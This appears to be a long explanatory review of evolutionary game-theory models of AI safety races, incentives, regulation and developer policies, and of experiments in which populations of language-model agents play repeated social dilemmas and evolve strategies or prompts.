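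The table shows average earnings per round for a prize of 10,000, 100 steps, a shared income of 4 and a safety cost of 1, all taken from their papers.

| Team and rival | p = 20% | p = 60% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against safe | 121.9 | 61.0 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61.6 | 30.8 | 23.1 | 7.7 |

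When p is 60 percent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent, a team with a safe rival does better by being safe too, so an industry that is already safe can stay that way. But safe policies spread only if more than about 81 percent of teams already have them, compared with about 17 percent when p is 90 percent. In the part of the dilemma zone up to about 67 percent, a safe industry will not stay safe, while from there to 78 percent the difficulty is mainly in getting enough teams to adopt safe policies in the first place.

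This difference could matter if some firms have more influence than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) extends the race to competitors that differ from one another. For example, many small firms might each compete only with one leading laboratory. If p is 70 percent and the leader is safe, a small firm earns 51 by being safe and 45.7 by being unsafe, so persuading the leader to be safe may be enough. If p is 60 percent, small firms earn more by being unsafe whatever the leader does.

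### Why small delays and extra rivals matter

The dilemma remains even if safety takes very little time, because a tiny lead still wins the whole prize. The dilemma zone runs from 9 to 70 percent when unsafe teams are 10 percent faster, and from 50 to 83 percent when they are twice as fast. As s approaches 1, the upper threshold falls only to 67 percent.

Adding more teams makes the problem worse. With five teams and s at 1.5, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, while the lower one stays at 33 percent. As the number of teams grows, so does the chance that at least one is unsafe and wins the race.

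Reciprocity does not help either, although it made cooperation viable in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Han and colleagues add teams that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Against an unsafe rival, such a team falls half a step behind in the first round. It then moves at the same speed and never catches up, so it loses the whole prize because of one safe round. A small chance that someone discovers unsafe work in a given round does not change the thresholds, because a team that is caught loses only that round's income.

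These results depend heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on such races, since shared safety benchmarks or joint testing could make real development less like an arms race. To calculate the effect of relaxing the assumption, suppose the teams divided the prize in proportion to their speed when the race ended, so that at s = 1.5 a slower team would get 40 percent. Selection would then favour safety above 33 percent, the same level at which safety becomes better for developers. Between 33 and about 44 percent, most teams would be safe but some unsafe ones would persist.

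Several AI companies can profit from the same market at once, so this may be closer to reality for ordinary products. The original assumption would fit better if the first firm to build some very powerful system could exclude everyone else. A windfall clause, under which the winner gives much of the prize to the public, would not by itself change the thresholds as long as the remaining prize was large, because B cancels out of both inequalities.

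### When regulation helps and when it does harm

A rule that forces both teams to be safe raises what each earns from 30.8 to 51 if p is 60 percent, but lowers it from 61.6 to 51 if p is 20 percent. Above 78 percent, the rule changes little, though it could still help an industry that started out unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know roughly how risky a technology is before they restrict it, but the risks often become clear only after people have adopted it.

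However, "harm" here means lower earnings for developers. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that ruin the safe rival, but the thresholds for a short race stay the same because a losing team has almost nothing to lose. They do not count effects on the public. If outsiders lost nine dollars for every dollar of prize destroyed in a disaster, and gained nothing from faster development, safety would be better overall once p exceeded about 3 percent, but selection would still favour unsafe policies up to 78 percent. Much of the zone where regulation is inadvisable according to the model would then become part of the dilemma.

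Their advice also changes with the length of the race. If the prize is a million steps away, income per round matters more than winning. With the numbers above, two safe teams earn 1 per round and two unsafe teams earn 2(1 − p), so unsafe development is better for developers until p reaches 50 percent. But selection favours the conditional teams over unsafe ones once p exceeds 25 percent. Han and colleagues suggest that governments may need to encourage risk-taking when p is between 25 and 50 percent.

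This reversal depends on the model's debatable assumption that a conditional team runs no risk of disaster, even when it copies an unsafe rival for nearly the whole race. If the model instead has a disaster wipe out both teams' earnings, the 25 percent threshold rises to 50 percent and conditional teams no longer lead to too much caution.

### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

Developers can also influence one another without a government. In Han, Pereira and colleagues' *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), a safe team can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, but this also slows the safe team. Such sanctions reduce unsafe development in much of the dilemma zone, and can work even if they slow both teams equally. In the extreme case, where both teams stop completely and neither wins, selection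 favours the sanctioning team over the unsafe one throughout the zone. However, if sanctions barely slow the safe team but greatly slow its rival, they also suppress unsafe development when the risk is low and developers would have gained from it.

Rewards avoid this problem. A rewarding team slows itself down to speed up a safe partner. Suppose each gives up 1.5 steps per round to add 3 to the other's progress. Two such teams move at 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5 steps per round, faster than an unsafe team, and selection favours them over unsafe teams once p exceeds 44 percent. But other safe teams can accept the help and give none. These free riders displace the rewarding teams, unsafe teams then displace the free riders, and the cycle begins again. In most cases sanctions reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards do. Han and colleagues therefore prefer sanctions for technologies known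 to be dangerous and rewards where the risk is unclear.

Voluntary agreements may combine some of the advantages of both. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models teams that can sign a pledge to develop safely, which takes effect only if both sign. A partner or an outside institution can slow a team that signs and then cheats, while a team that refuses to sign may take risks without punishment. The most successful signatories develop safely with other signatories, punish cheats and develop unsafely against anyone who has not signed. Developing unsafely against non-signatories protects them, because a rival gains no speed advantage by refusing to sign.

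At low risk, teams that openly refuse the pledge become most common. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, signatories that punish cheats become most common, and at high risk most teams are safe without any agreement. The system adjusts to the level of risk without a regulator estimating it. Some cheats survive if punishment harms them too little relative to the burden on the punishers. Leaving non-signatories alone makes sense only if a disaster would mainly harm them. If the technology could harm the public, such a pledge would leave out the firms that regulators most need to reach.

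### Users, regulators and the press

In recent models, users and regulators have their own strategies. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), for example, uses separate replicator equations for government regulators, AI companies and users. A company's success then depends on the strategies of regulators and users, which also change over time.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a game in which users choose whether to trust an AI system, developers choose whether to follow the rules, and regulators choose whether to enforce them. Suppose a user gains 10 from a safe system and loses 20 from an unsafe one. A user who trusts a system at random gains on average only if more than two thirds of systems are safe. But if users cannot tell which developers are safe, a safe developer attracts no more customers than an unsafe one, and the unsafe one saves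 the cost of safety. The share of unsafe developers therefore grows until users no longer gain by trusting, and then safe developers lose their customers too.

Users can prevent this if they have information to base their trust on. In one version of the game, they trust AI systems only if the regulator has a good reputation, so the industry loses customers when regulators are lax. The subtitle of Alalawi, Bova and colleagues' *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) calls discerning users "vital" to effective regulation. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users adjust how often they check a system as they gain experience with it. Regulators do not evolve in this model, but unsafe developers can still persist or even dominate when punishment is weak.

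Journalists could provide some of the information that users lack. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators as a fourth population. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), bad publicity damages developers' reputations, which can be enough for safe products and widespread adoption to evolve together. Media pressure fails if the reporting is too unreliable, or if following the news or making products safe costs too much.

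### How people and language models play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a short version of the race in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each. The player in front won a prize, but could lose everything. The chance of this rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

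The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the rival's previous choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

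The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safely, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant only in the analysis that accounted for first-round choices. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without competition.

Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model to the results. With strong selection, the model predicts that players will always be unsafe when the risk is 10 percent, start unsafe and then copy their rival when it is 60 percent, and start safe and then copy their rival when it is 90 percent. The version that best fits people's behaviour has very weak selection and frequent random changes of strategy. This makes it doubtful that copying successful players explains much of the results, and the participants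 were not choosing whom to imitate anyway.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played the same race. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted quite differently to risk and to their rivals. Some recalled the rules well but lost track of the race or miscalculated payoffs, so unsafe choices were not necessarily strategic.

### The safety policies of 2026

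According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. It dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in its announcement, quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

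This is close to the reasoning behind the second row of the table, where a safe team with an unsafe rival earns almost nothing. It is some evidence that the incentive in the model exists, or at least that a leading developer believes it does. But Anthropic was anticipating what its rivals would do, whereas teams in the model copy whoever has done well. A theory in which firms plan ahead would predict the same decision. Anthropic gave another reason, that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for.

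Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for risk reports and external review, and it has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, so the company did not simply switch from "safe" to "unsafe". It revised the policy four more times between February and July. Firms can strengthen or weaken the many parts of a real policy separately, which a model with only two strategies cannot capture.

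Seven months after the February revision, developers moved in the other direction. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed requiring frontier developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month.

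This resembles the model of voluntary commitments in that one firm's pledge was followed by another's. In the model, though, a pledge binds a team only if its rival also signs, and a team that breaks its pledge loses speed. Amodei made his commitment alone, and breaking a public promise carries no automatic penalty. The model also assumes that rivals can find out who is keeping their word, which evaluators inside a company could make possible. But evaluators may slow development very little, in which case accepting them is little evidence of whether a firm would accept a long delay.

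Neither episode shows whether AI development is in the dilemma zone, because nobody has measured p or s for a frontier developer. A firm might accept evaluators because a disaster would ruin it, because it expects regulation, or because customers want reassurance. To test whether selection is occurring, researchers would need a record of many developers' policies over several years, including which firms gained customers or investment and whether others then copied them. With so few leading developers, researchers might still be unable to tell whether a policy had helped a firm or the firm had just been lucky.

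## Populations of language-model agents in repeated games

Researchers can study selection among AI systems by putting language-model agents through many generations of competition. The agents play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the strategies or models that score higher become more common. In some experiments, agents pass on strategies as written advice. In others, researchers measure how well existing models do against one another and calculate which would spread if people copied the winners.

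### Advice passed down the generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 copies of one model play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair may give units to the other, who receives twice the amount given. Everyone becomes richer if all agents give, but a donor keeps more by giving nothing. No two agents meet twice, so a donor cannot expect the recipient to repay it, but it can see how the recipient has treated others.

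After the last round, the richer half of the agents survives. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own. The process continues for ten generations. New agents inherit strategies as text, with some variation, and an agent's fitness is its final wealth.

A population can sustain giving if donors refuse to help agents with a bad record. In the standard theory, this keeps out simple free riders if qb > c, where b is the recipient's benefit, c is the donor's cost and q is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. Here b is twice c, so q only has to exceed one half. As with tit-for-tat, however, agents who give to everyone can become common while there are no free riders, and free riders can then return.

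Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Over the generations, Claude's strategies came to include more elaborate ways to punish free riders, while GPT-4o's became more distrustful. When Vallinder and Hughes let agents punish others at a cost to themselves, only Claude's scores improved. Populations of the same model also varied between runs, depending on the strategies the first generation happened to write.

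The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to selection. New agents rewrite the advice they read, and if the model tends to make strategies slightly more cooperative when rewriting them, cooperation would increase even if survivors were chosen at random. In the Price equation, that change belongs to the transmission term. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen survivors would separate this effect from selection.

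### Games that may end at any moment

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They varied the chance that a game would end after each round, partly so that models could not rely on memorised answers.

The chance that the game ends after each round determines whether cooperating earns more than defecting. Suppose the payoffs are the usual ones and a partner cooperates until the first defection, then defects for good. If the chance is 10 percent, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points on average and one who always defects earns 14. If it is 75 percent, the cooperator earns 4 and the defector 5.3. They earn the same at 50 percent.

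Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was disastrous for them in hostile populations. These results don't establish a fixed trait of either company's models, since GPT-4o had been the least successful cooperator in the donor game a year earlier. The two experiments used different model versions and different games.

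### Strategies written in advance

Language models often play badly when asked for one move at a time. Willis and colleagues (*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, 2025) therefore had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turn them into computer programs. The prompts asked for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. In the simulation, each of 12 agents has one of these three attitudes and plays every match with a randomly drawn strategy of that kind. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be copied, and the copies inherit their attitude. This repeats until all 12 agents have the same attitude.

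If payoffs had no effect, aggressive agents would take over in a third of runs that start with equal numbers of each type. With the plainest prompt, they took over in 14 percent of runs for ChatGPT-4o and 4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May with four newer models and found similar results. Aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs from an equal start, depending on the model and the prompt. Cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. That count is only partly informative, because neutral strategies cooperated almost as much as cooperative ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plain prompt, neutral agents won four more of the 500 runs than cooperative agents did.

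Aggressive strategies did badly because they earned less than cooperative ones. Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated with one another 99 percent of the time, but with aggressive ones only 30 percent of the time. In an evenly mixed population, a cooperative agent would earn about 2.6 points per round and an aggressive one about 1.6. In a population of two cooperative, eight aggressive and two neutral agents, each cooperative agent would still earn 2.2 and each aggressive one 1.3. Most of the "cooperative" strategies were reciprocal, and in theory selection also favours reciprocators once there are enough of them.

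Mistakes weaken this advantage. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. When each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed, aggressive takeovers became more common for every model and prompt.

### How much the prompt decides

The table shows how often aggressive agents took over in the May experiment when they started with 8 of the 12 places and no agent made mistakes. By chance alone, they would take over 67 percent of the time.

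| Model | Plain prompt | Disguised as a real-world story | Plain strategy, revised by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

In Zúñiga Bolívar's results, the choice of prompt matters at least as much as the company behind the model, though Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company is the best predictor of the outcome. For a given prompt, the gap between the highest and lowest model is 24 to 34 percentage points, while for a given model the gap between prompts is 24 to 47.

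The second column is also some evidence that models recognise textbook games. Aggressive agents did better with all four models when the prompt presented the dilemma as something like a trade negotiation, without game-theory terms. A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma can draw on the many writings about tit-for-tat and why it wins, but it may not do so when the game looks like a business negotiation. This is only one possible explanation, because the reworded prompt changes more than the name of the game.

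Letting models revise their strategies raised the rate of aggressive takeovers, a risk Zúñiga Bolívar warns about, but the revised strategies labelled aggressive mostly did not behave aggressively. Claude's earned 2.4 points per round against one another, compared with 1.0 before revision and 3 for full cooperation. A takeover by agents using these strategies would therefore do much less damage than one by agents using the original ones.

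The person or program that codes a strategy can also affect the result. In the May study, one of each company's own models coded its strategies, so poor programming could look like a cooperative or aggressive disposition. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to code the strategies of four Chinese models. With the plain prompt and an equal start, aggressive agents took over in 1 percent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 in between. The average was 5 percent, the same as for the four Western models in May. Results therefore differed more between laboratories than between the Chinese and Western groups.

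Cooperation was the most common outcome in 6 of the 12 Chinese combinations, but in 9 when another model did some of the coding. Qwen3-Max wrote the most ruthless strategies, which never cooperated. They earned less than half as much as its cooperative strategies because their opponents retaliated.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

In the experiments with written strategies, the same two players met for 1,000 rounds. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without the advantage of repeated play and which rules can replace it. They had six models play four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a game of investment and trust, a price-cutting game and a three-player public goods game. The prompts hid the games' names and told each model to maximise its own points. Without added rules, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the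 time in most of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms. In the first, players met the same partner repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round. In the second, they changed partners but could see each new partner's record. In the third, they could hand their decision to a mediator, and in the fourth, they could sign a contract that moved points between players depending on what they did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

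In the prisoner's dilemma used here, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector gets 3 from a cooperator, who gets nothing. A useful mediator cooperates for both players if both use it, and defects for the player who uses it if only one does. A player who uses it gets 2 points if the partner also uses it and 1 if the partner defects, so using it is never worse than defecting. A contract can create a stronger incentive to cooperate. If anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points, a defector gets 1 point against a cooperator instead of 3, and a cooperator gets 2 points whatever the other player does.

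The table gives average results across the four games, on a scale where players earn 0 if all defect and 1 if all cooperate. The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of the replicator equation, starting from equal shares of the six models.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
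| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made cooperation nearly universal where a mechanism supported it, and eliminated the remaining cooperation where none did. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoffs and showed little concern for others. Under rules that support cooperation, selection may not distinguish selfish models from generous ones.

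Reputation supported cooperation much less than expected. In theory, all the mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, but each also allows an outcome in which everyone defects. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Giving them more information about the partner's earlier partners slightly reduced cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes had found that Claude populations could build cooperation on reputation, but their experiment ran over several generations and included no other companies' models.

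### Early winners that selection removes

A model's success in a mixed population may depend on partners that selection later removes. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common. After selection, it earned the second-lowest, and its share of the population had fallen almost to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been too generous towards models that sometimes defected. As those models became rarer, its average payoff across the games with contracts rose from 0.56 to 0.80.

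A model that ranks first in a single tournament can fall behind when the mix of partners changes. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that an exploitative model earns 4 points from naive partners and 1 from careful ones, while a careful model earns 2 from either. If half the partners are naive, the exploitative model averages 2.5 points, so it ranks first and becomes more common. Once fewer than a third are naive, it earns less than the careful model.

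The result after 1,000 steps exaggerates the effect small differences would have in a real market. In the version of the replicator equation that Tewolde and colleagues used, a model that always earned 0.1 points more than another would double its share relative to the other about every 70 steps, so the ratio of their shares would grow about 22,000-fold over 1,000 steps. Customers do switch models, but new versions would probably arrive long before such a small advantage had that much effect. The measurements behind the result are also rough, since each combination of models played only three times.

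### Models that barely respond to the stakes

Evolutionary calculations assume that payoffs change behaviour, but individual models can respond to payoffs oddly or not at all. In Han and colleagues' payoff-scaling experiment, the models as a group cooperated more at higher stakes, contrary to the evolutionary forecast. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 account for most of this contrast. In all 80 versions of the evolutionary model that Han and colleagues tried, permanent defection was more common at the highest stakes than at the lowest.

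Each agent's prompt also included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two lowest stakes, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, and Qwen3 and Grok did so at every level. The experiment does not explain why, but it shows that a label in a prompt is poor evidence of what an agent will do. If people copied prompts based on the results they produced, a prompt that calls an agent selfish could spread because it made the agent cooperate.

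*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., October 2026) tested how language models respond to risk. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 keeps the other 20 if the group reaches the target, while players in a group that contributes nothing keep 40(1 − p) each on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile only if p is above one half.

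Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. When the risk was zero and there was no catastrophe to prevent, Grok 4.20 contributed 37 of its 40 units, and only GPT-5.6 Luna kept everything. When Huynh and colleagues asked the models which plan paid better, three mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount in both cases.

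The original prompt did not specify a goal for the players. Adding a sentence telling each model that only its own final cash mattered reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 20 to 1.4. Both still contributed their usual 20 units at a risk of 10 percent. Extreme caution could explain that, but not the earlier contributions at zero risk. A model that seems cooperative may only be splitting costs equally out of habit.

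### Who competes with whom

Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to calculate which models would spread by imitation under the Fermi rule, and found that the result depended on population size. In a population made up of a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. With 30 agents who formed groups of six at random, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. The shift from Qwen to Gemini occurred with as few as seven or eight agents.

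Qwen3 typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. In a group with five Gemini agents that contribute 20 units each, this leaves the pool at 118, 2 units short of the target. If p is 90 percent, each Gemini agent keeps 2 units on average and Qwen3 keeps 2.2. Qwen3 would keep 20 if it contributed 2 units in the last round too, but it still does better than the rest of its group, and agents in a population of six have nobody else to copy.

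In a population of 30 with one Qwen3 agent, most Gemini agents play in groups that reach the target. Even if every group with the Qwen3 agent failed, Gemini agents would average about 17 units, far more than 2.2. Selection then works against the agent that makes its group fail. The calculation also depends on other assumptions, since the winners changed when selection was weak or one of the candidate models was absent.

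This may seem to conflict with *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), in which larger groups cooperated less. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini supplied strategies for three social dilemmas, and agents imitated high earners. With 64 players in each game, selfish strategies prevailed and welfare collapsed in all three. With four players, cooperation partly survived in the public goods and shared-resource games, but not in the collective-risk game.

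Huynh and colleagues added more groups of six players, so copies of agents from successful groups could replace agents from failing ones. The other study added players to a single game, which makes each contribution matter less to the player who makes it. An online market with thousands of separate small teams of agents could therefore favour cooperation, while thousands of agents drawing on one shared resource could destroy that resource.

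### What these calculations leave fixed

In most of these studies, researchers measure how much each model or strategy earns against the others, put the results in a payoff table and calculate whose share of the population would grow. This changes the models' shares but not their weights. Cooperation rose to nearly 100 percent in CoopEval because models that handled the mechanisms badly lost their share, not because any model became more cooperative.

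The calculation still describes a real process. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a new generation could represent users who switch to a better-performing agent, or companies that replace a weak model or prompt. But the calculation covers only the selection term of the Price equation and leaves out what developers change when they train a successor. In CoopEval, all the models were also instructed to pursue their own points, so they differed in how well they did so. The result is therefore better evidence about which skills and habits would spread than about which goals would.

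Using a language model adds little if its strategy is fixed in advance. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents shared restaurant bills, punished one another and copied strategies that earned higher payoffs. The models followed their assigned strategies with 100 percent accuracy when choosing whether to cooperate, so a few lines of ordinary code could have replaced them. Higher punishment led to cooperation, as an older mathematical model had predicted.

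### Prompts that evolve

A few experiments let the copied text change. Huynh and colleagues cite one from 2026 in which prompts evolved towards defection when individuals competed, but remained prosocial when selection acted on groups. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, did not use a social dilemma and added the control that the donor game lacked.

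Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered multiplication problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Only their system prompts differed. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token, or fragment of text, they wrote. A new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt, using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know about the payments and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan to survive.

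Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market that punished errors. In the market that charged for text, it fell from 37 to 10 percent, while the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Wrong answers were not rewarded, but the model calculates more accurately when it writes out the steps, so prompts that discouraged writing also led to errors. In 8 of 10 runs of this market, every prompt in the final population descended from a single ancestor.

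In the control, Pilgrim and colleagues chose at random which two agents to remove each round and which prompts to copy. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent, although with only ten runs this could be due to chance. If the rise is real, rewriting alone tends to make prompts more thorough. In that case, selection for short answers had to overcome a transmission term that favored thoroughness, and rewriting produced part of the gain in the accurate market.

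This directly demonstrates that selection can change how a population of AI agents behaves without changing the model or giving any agent a motive to compete. The case is deliberately simple, because the researchers chose two traits they knew to be linked and a customer who never checks the answers. If the customer checked more than about two thirds of the answers and charged 500 units for each error it found, an agent whose answers matched the careful population's in accuracy and length would do better than one from the terse population. If text cost half as much, checking about a third would be enough.

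## Which goals spread when others can or cannot see them

The tournaments with language models mostly tested how well agents pursued a goal that researchers gave them. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied populations in which agents have different goals. The agents in these studies all reason equally well, but some want money for themselves, some want fairness, and some want their rivals to do badly. Which of these goals becomes common depends largely on whether agents can see one another's goals before they act.

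A goal is "visible" here if other agents can see it. A chain of thought that only the developer can read does not make a goal visible, because it cannot change how a rival or a trading partner behaves.

### The indirect evolutionary approach

Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari introduced the standard method, which economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. Each agent inherits preferences, a ranking of the possible outcomes, and chooses the action it likes best given what it expects others to do. Everyone's actions determine the material payoffs, and preferences spread if the agents who hold them get higher payoffs. The approach is called indirect because selection acts on preferences only through the actions they lead to.

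The models usually assume that agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could get an outcome it prefers by changing only its own action. The review *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) calls this assumption a useful first approach and does not claim that people always play this way.

No agent can earn more than a payoff maximiser if the others' actions are fixed, but a payoff maximiser can earn less than other agents when people act differently depending on whom they face. Suppose a thief can take goods worth 3 from their owner. If the owner then chases the thief, the owner loses a further 1 and the thief loses 5. A payoff-maximising owner won't give chase, since that would only add to the loss, and thieves who know this will rob it. Thieves will leave alone an owner known to enjoy revenge, because they expect a chase and a net loss of 2.

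The taste for revenge benefits owners because thieves can see it. If thieves could not tell the owners apart, they might rob them all, and the vengeful owners would lose 4 each time instead of 3. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, similarly argued that an urge to return harm can spread even when retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling had already discussed the advantage of being committed to a response.

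### Agents that cooperate with their own kind

A visible goal can also make cooperation possible. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator), payoff maximisers always defect. Agents with an "assurance" goal value exploiting a cooperator at 2 instead of 5, so they prefer to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector.

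If types are visible, two assurance agents can safely cooperate, while an assurance agent that meets a maximiser defects. When assurance agents make up a share x of the population, they earn on average

3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x

The maximisers earn 1 point from everybody, so assurance agents spread from any starting share until they have taken over. Assurance agents never try to earn more than the maximisers, and they are willing to give up the 5 points they could take from a fellow cooperator.

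This example assumes that two assurance agents coordinate on cooperating. If each expected the other to defect, both would defect and earn the same as everyone else.

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved that when agents meet at random in pairs and can see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other common strategy would earn both players more. If a population plays inefficiently, newcomers such as the assurance agents can treat residents as residents treat one another, but play a better strategy among themselves. They lose nothing against residents and gain whenever they meet each other.

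Efficiency in this sense concerns only the two players. If they are sellers who could compete on price, the efficient outcome for them is a cartel, which raises prices for their customers. The result also applies to outcomes and does not single out one goal, since fairness, loyalty and fear of punishment could all produce the same cooperation.

### A visible goal that is spiteful

Visibility can favour aggression too. In Alger's main example, two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other y, the first earns

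(10 − y/2)x − x²

When two fishers share a lake, the more one fishes, the less the other gains from extra effort. Two payoff maximisers each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. Suppose one fisher is instead spiteful and subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own when deciding how much to fish. It raises its effort to about 4.52, and the maximiser, which sees that its rival is spiteful, cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful fisher earns about 16.02, slightly more than maximisers earn against each other, so a few such fishers can invade a population of maximisers.

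They cannot take over, since two of them together earn only 14.8. By the same formulas, their share would settle at about 13 percent. Milder spite does better. Here are the earnings when the spiteful fisher subtracts only a fifth of the rival's payoff:

| | Rival maximises payoff | Rival is mildly spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | 16.00 | 15.58 |
| Mildly spiteful fisher | 16.07 | 15.63 |

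Mild spite earns more than the other goal against an opponent with either goal, so it spreads from any starting share of the population. The choice between the two goals is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and every agent ends up earning 15.63 instead of 16.

Alger reports that −1/5 is the only stable weight for this lake if agents can differ only in how much weight they give to the other's payoff. If we replace −1/2 in the formula with k, the stable weight is k/(2 − k). This weight is negative when one agent's effort makes the other's less worthwhile, as in fishing, and positive when it makes the other's more worthwhile, as in teamwork. When k is 1/2, the stable agents count a third of their partner's payoff as their own. They earn about 46.9 each, compared with 44.4 each for two payoff maximisers, because each works harder knowing that the other will.

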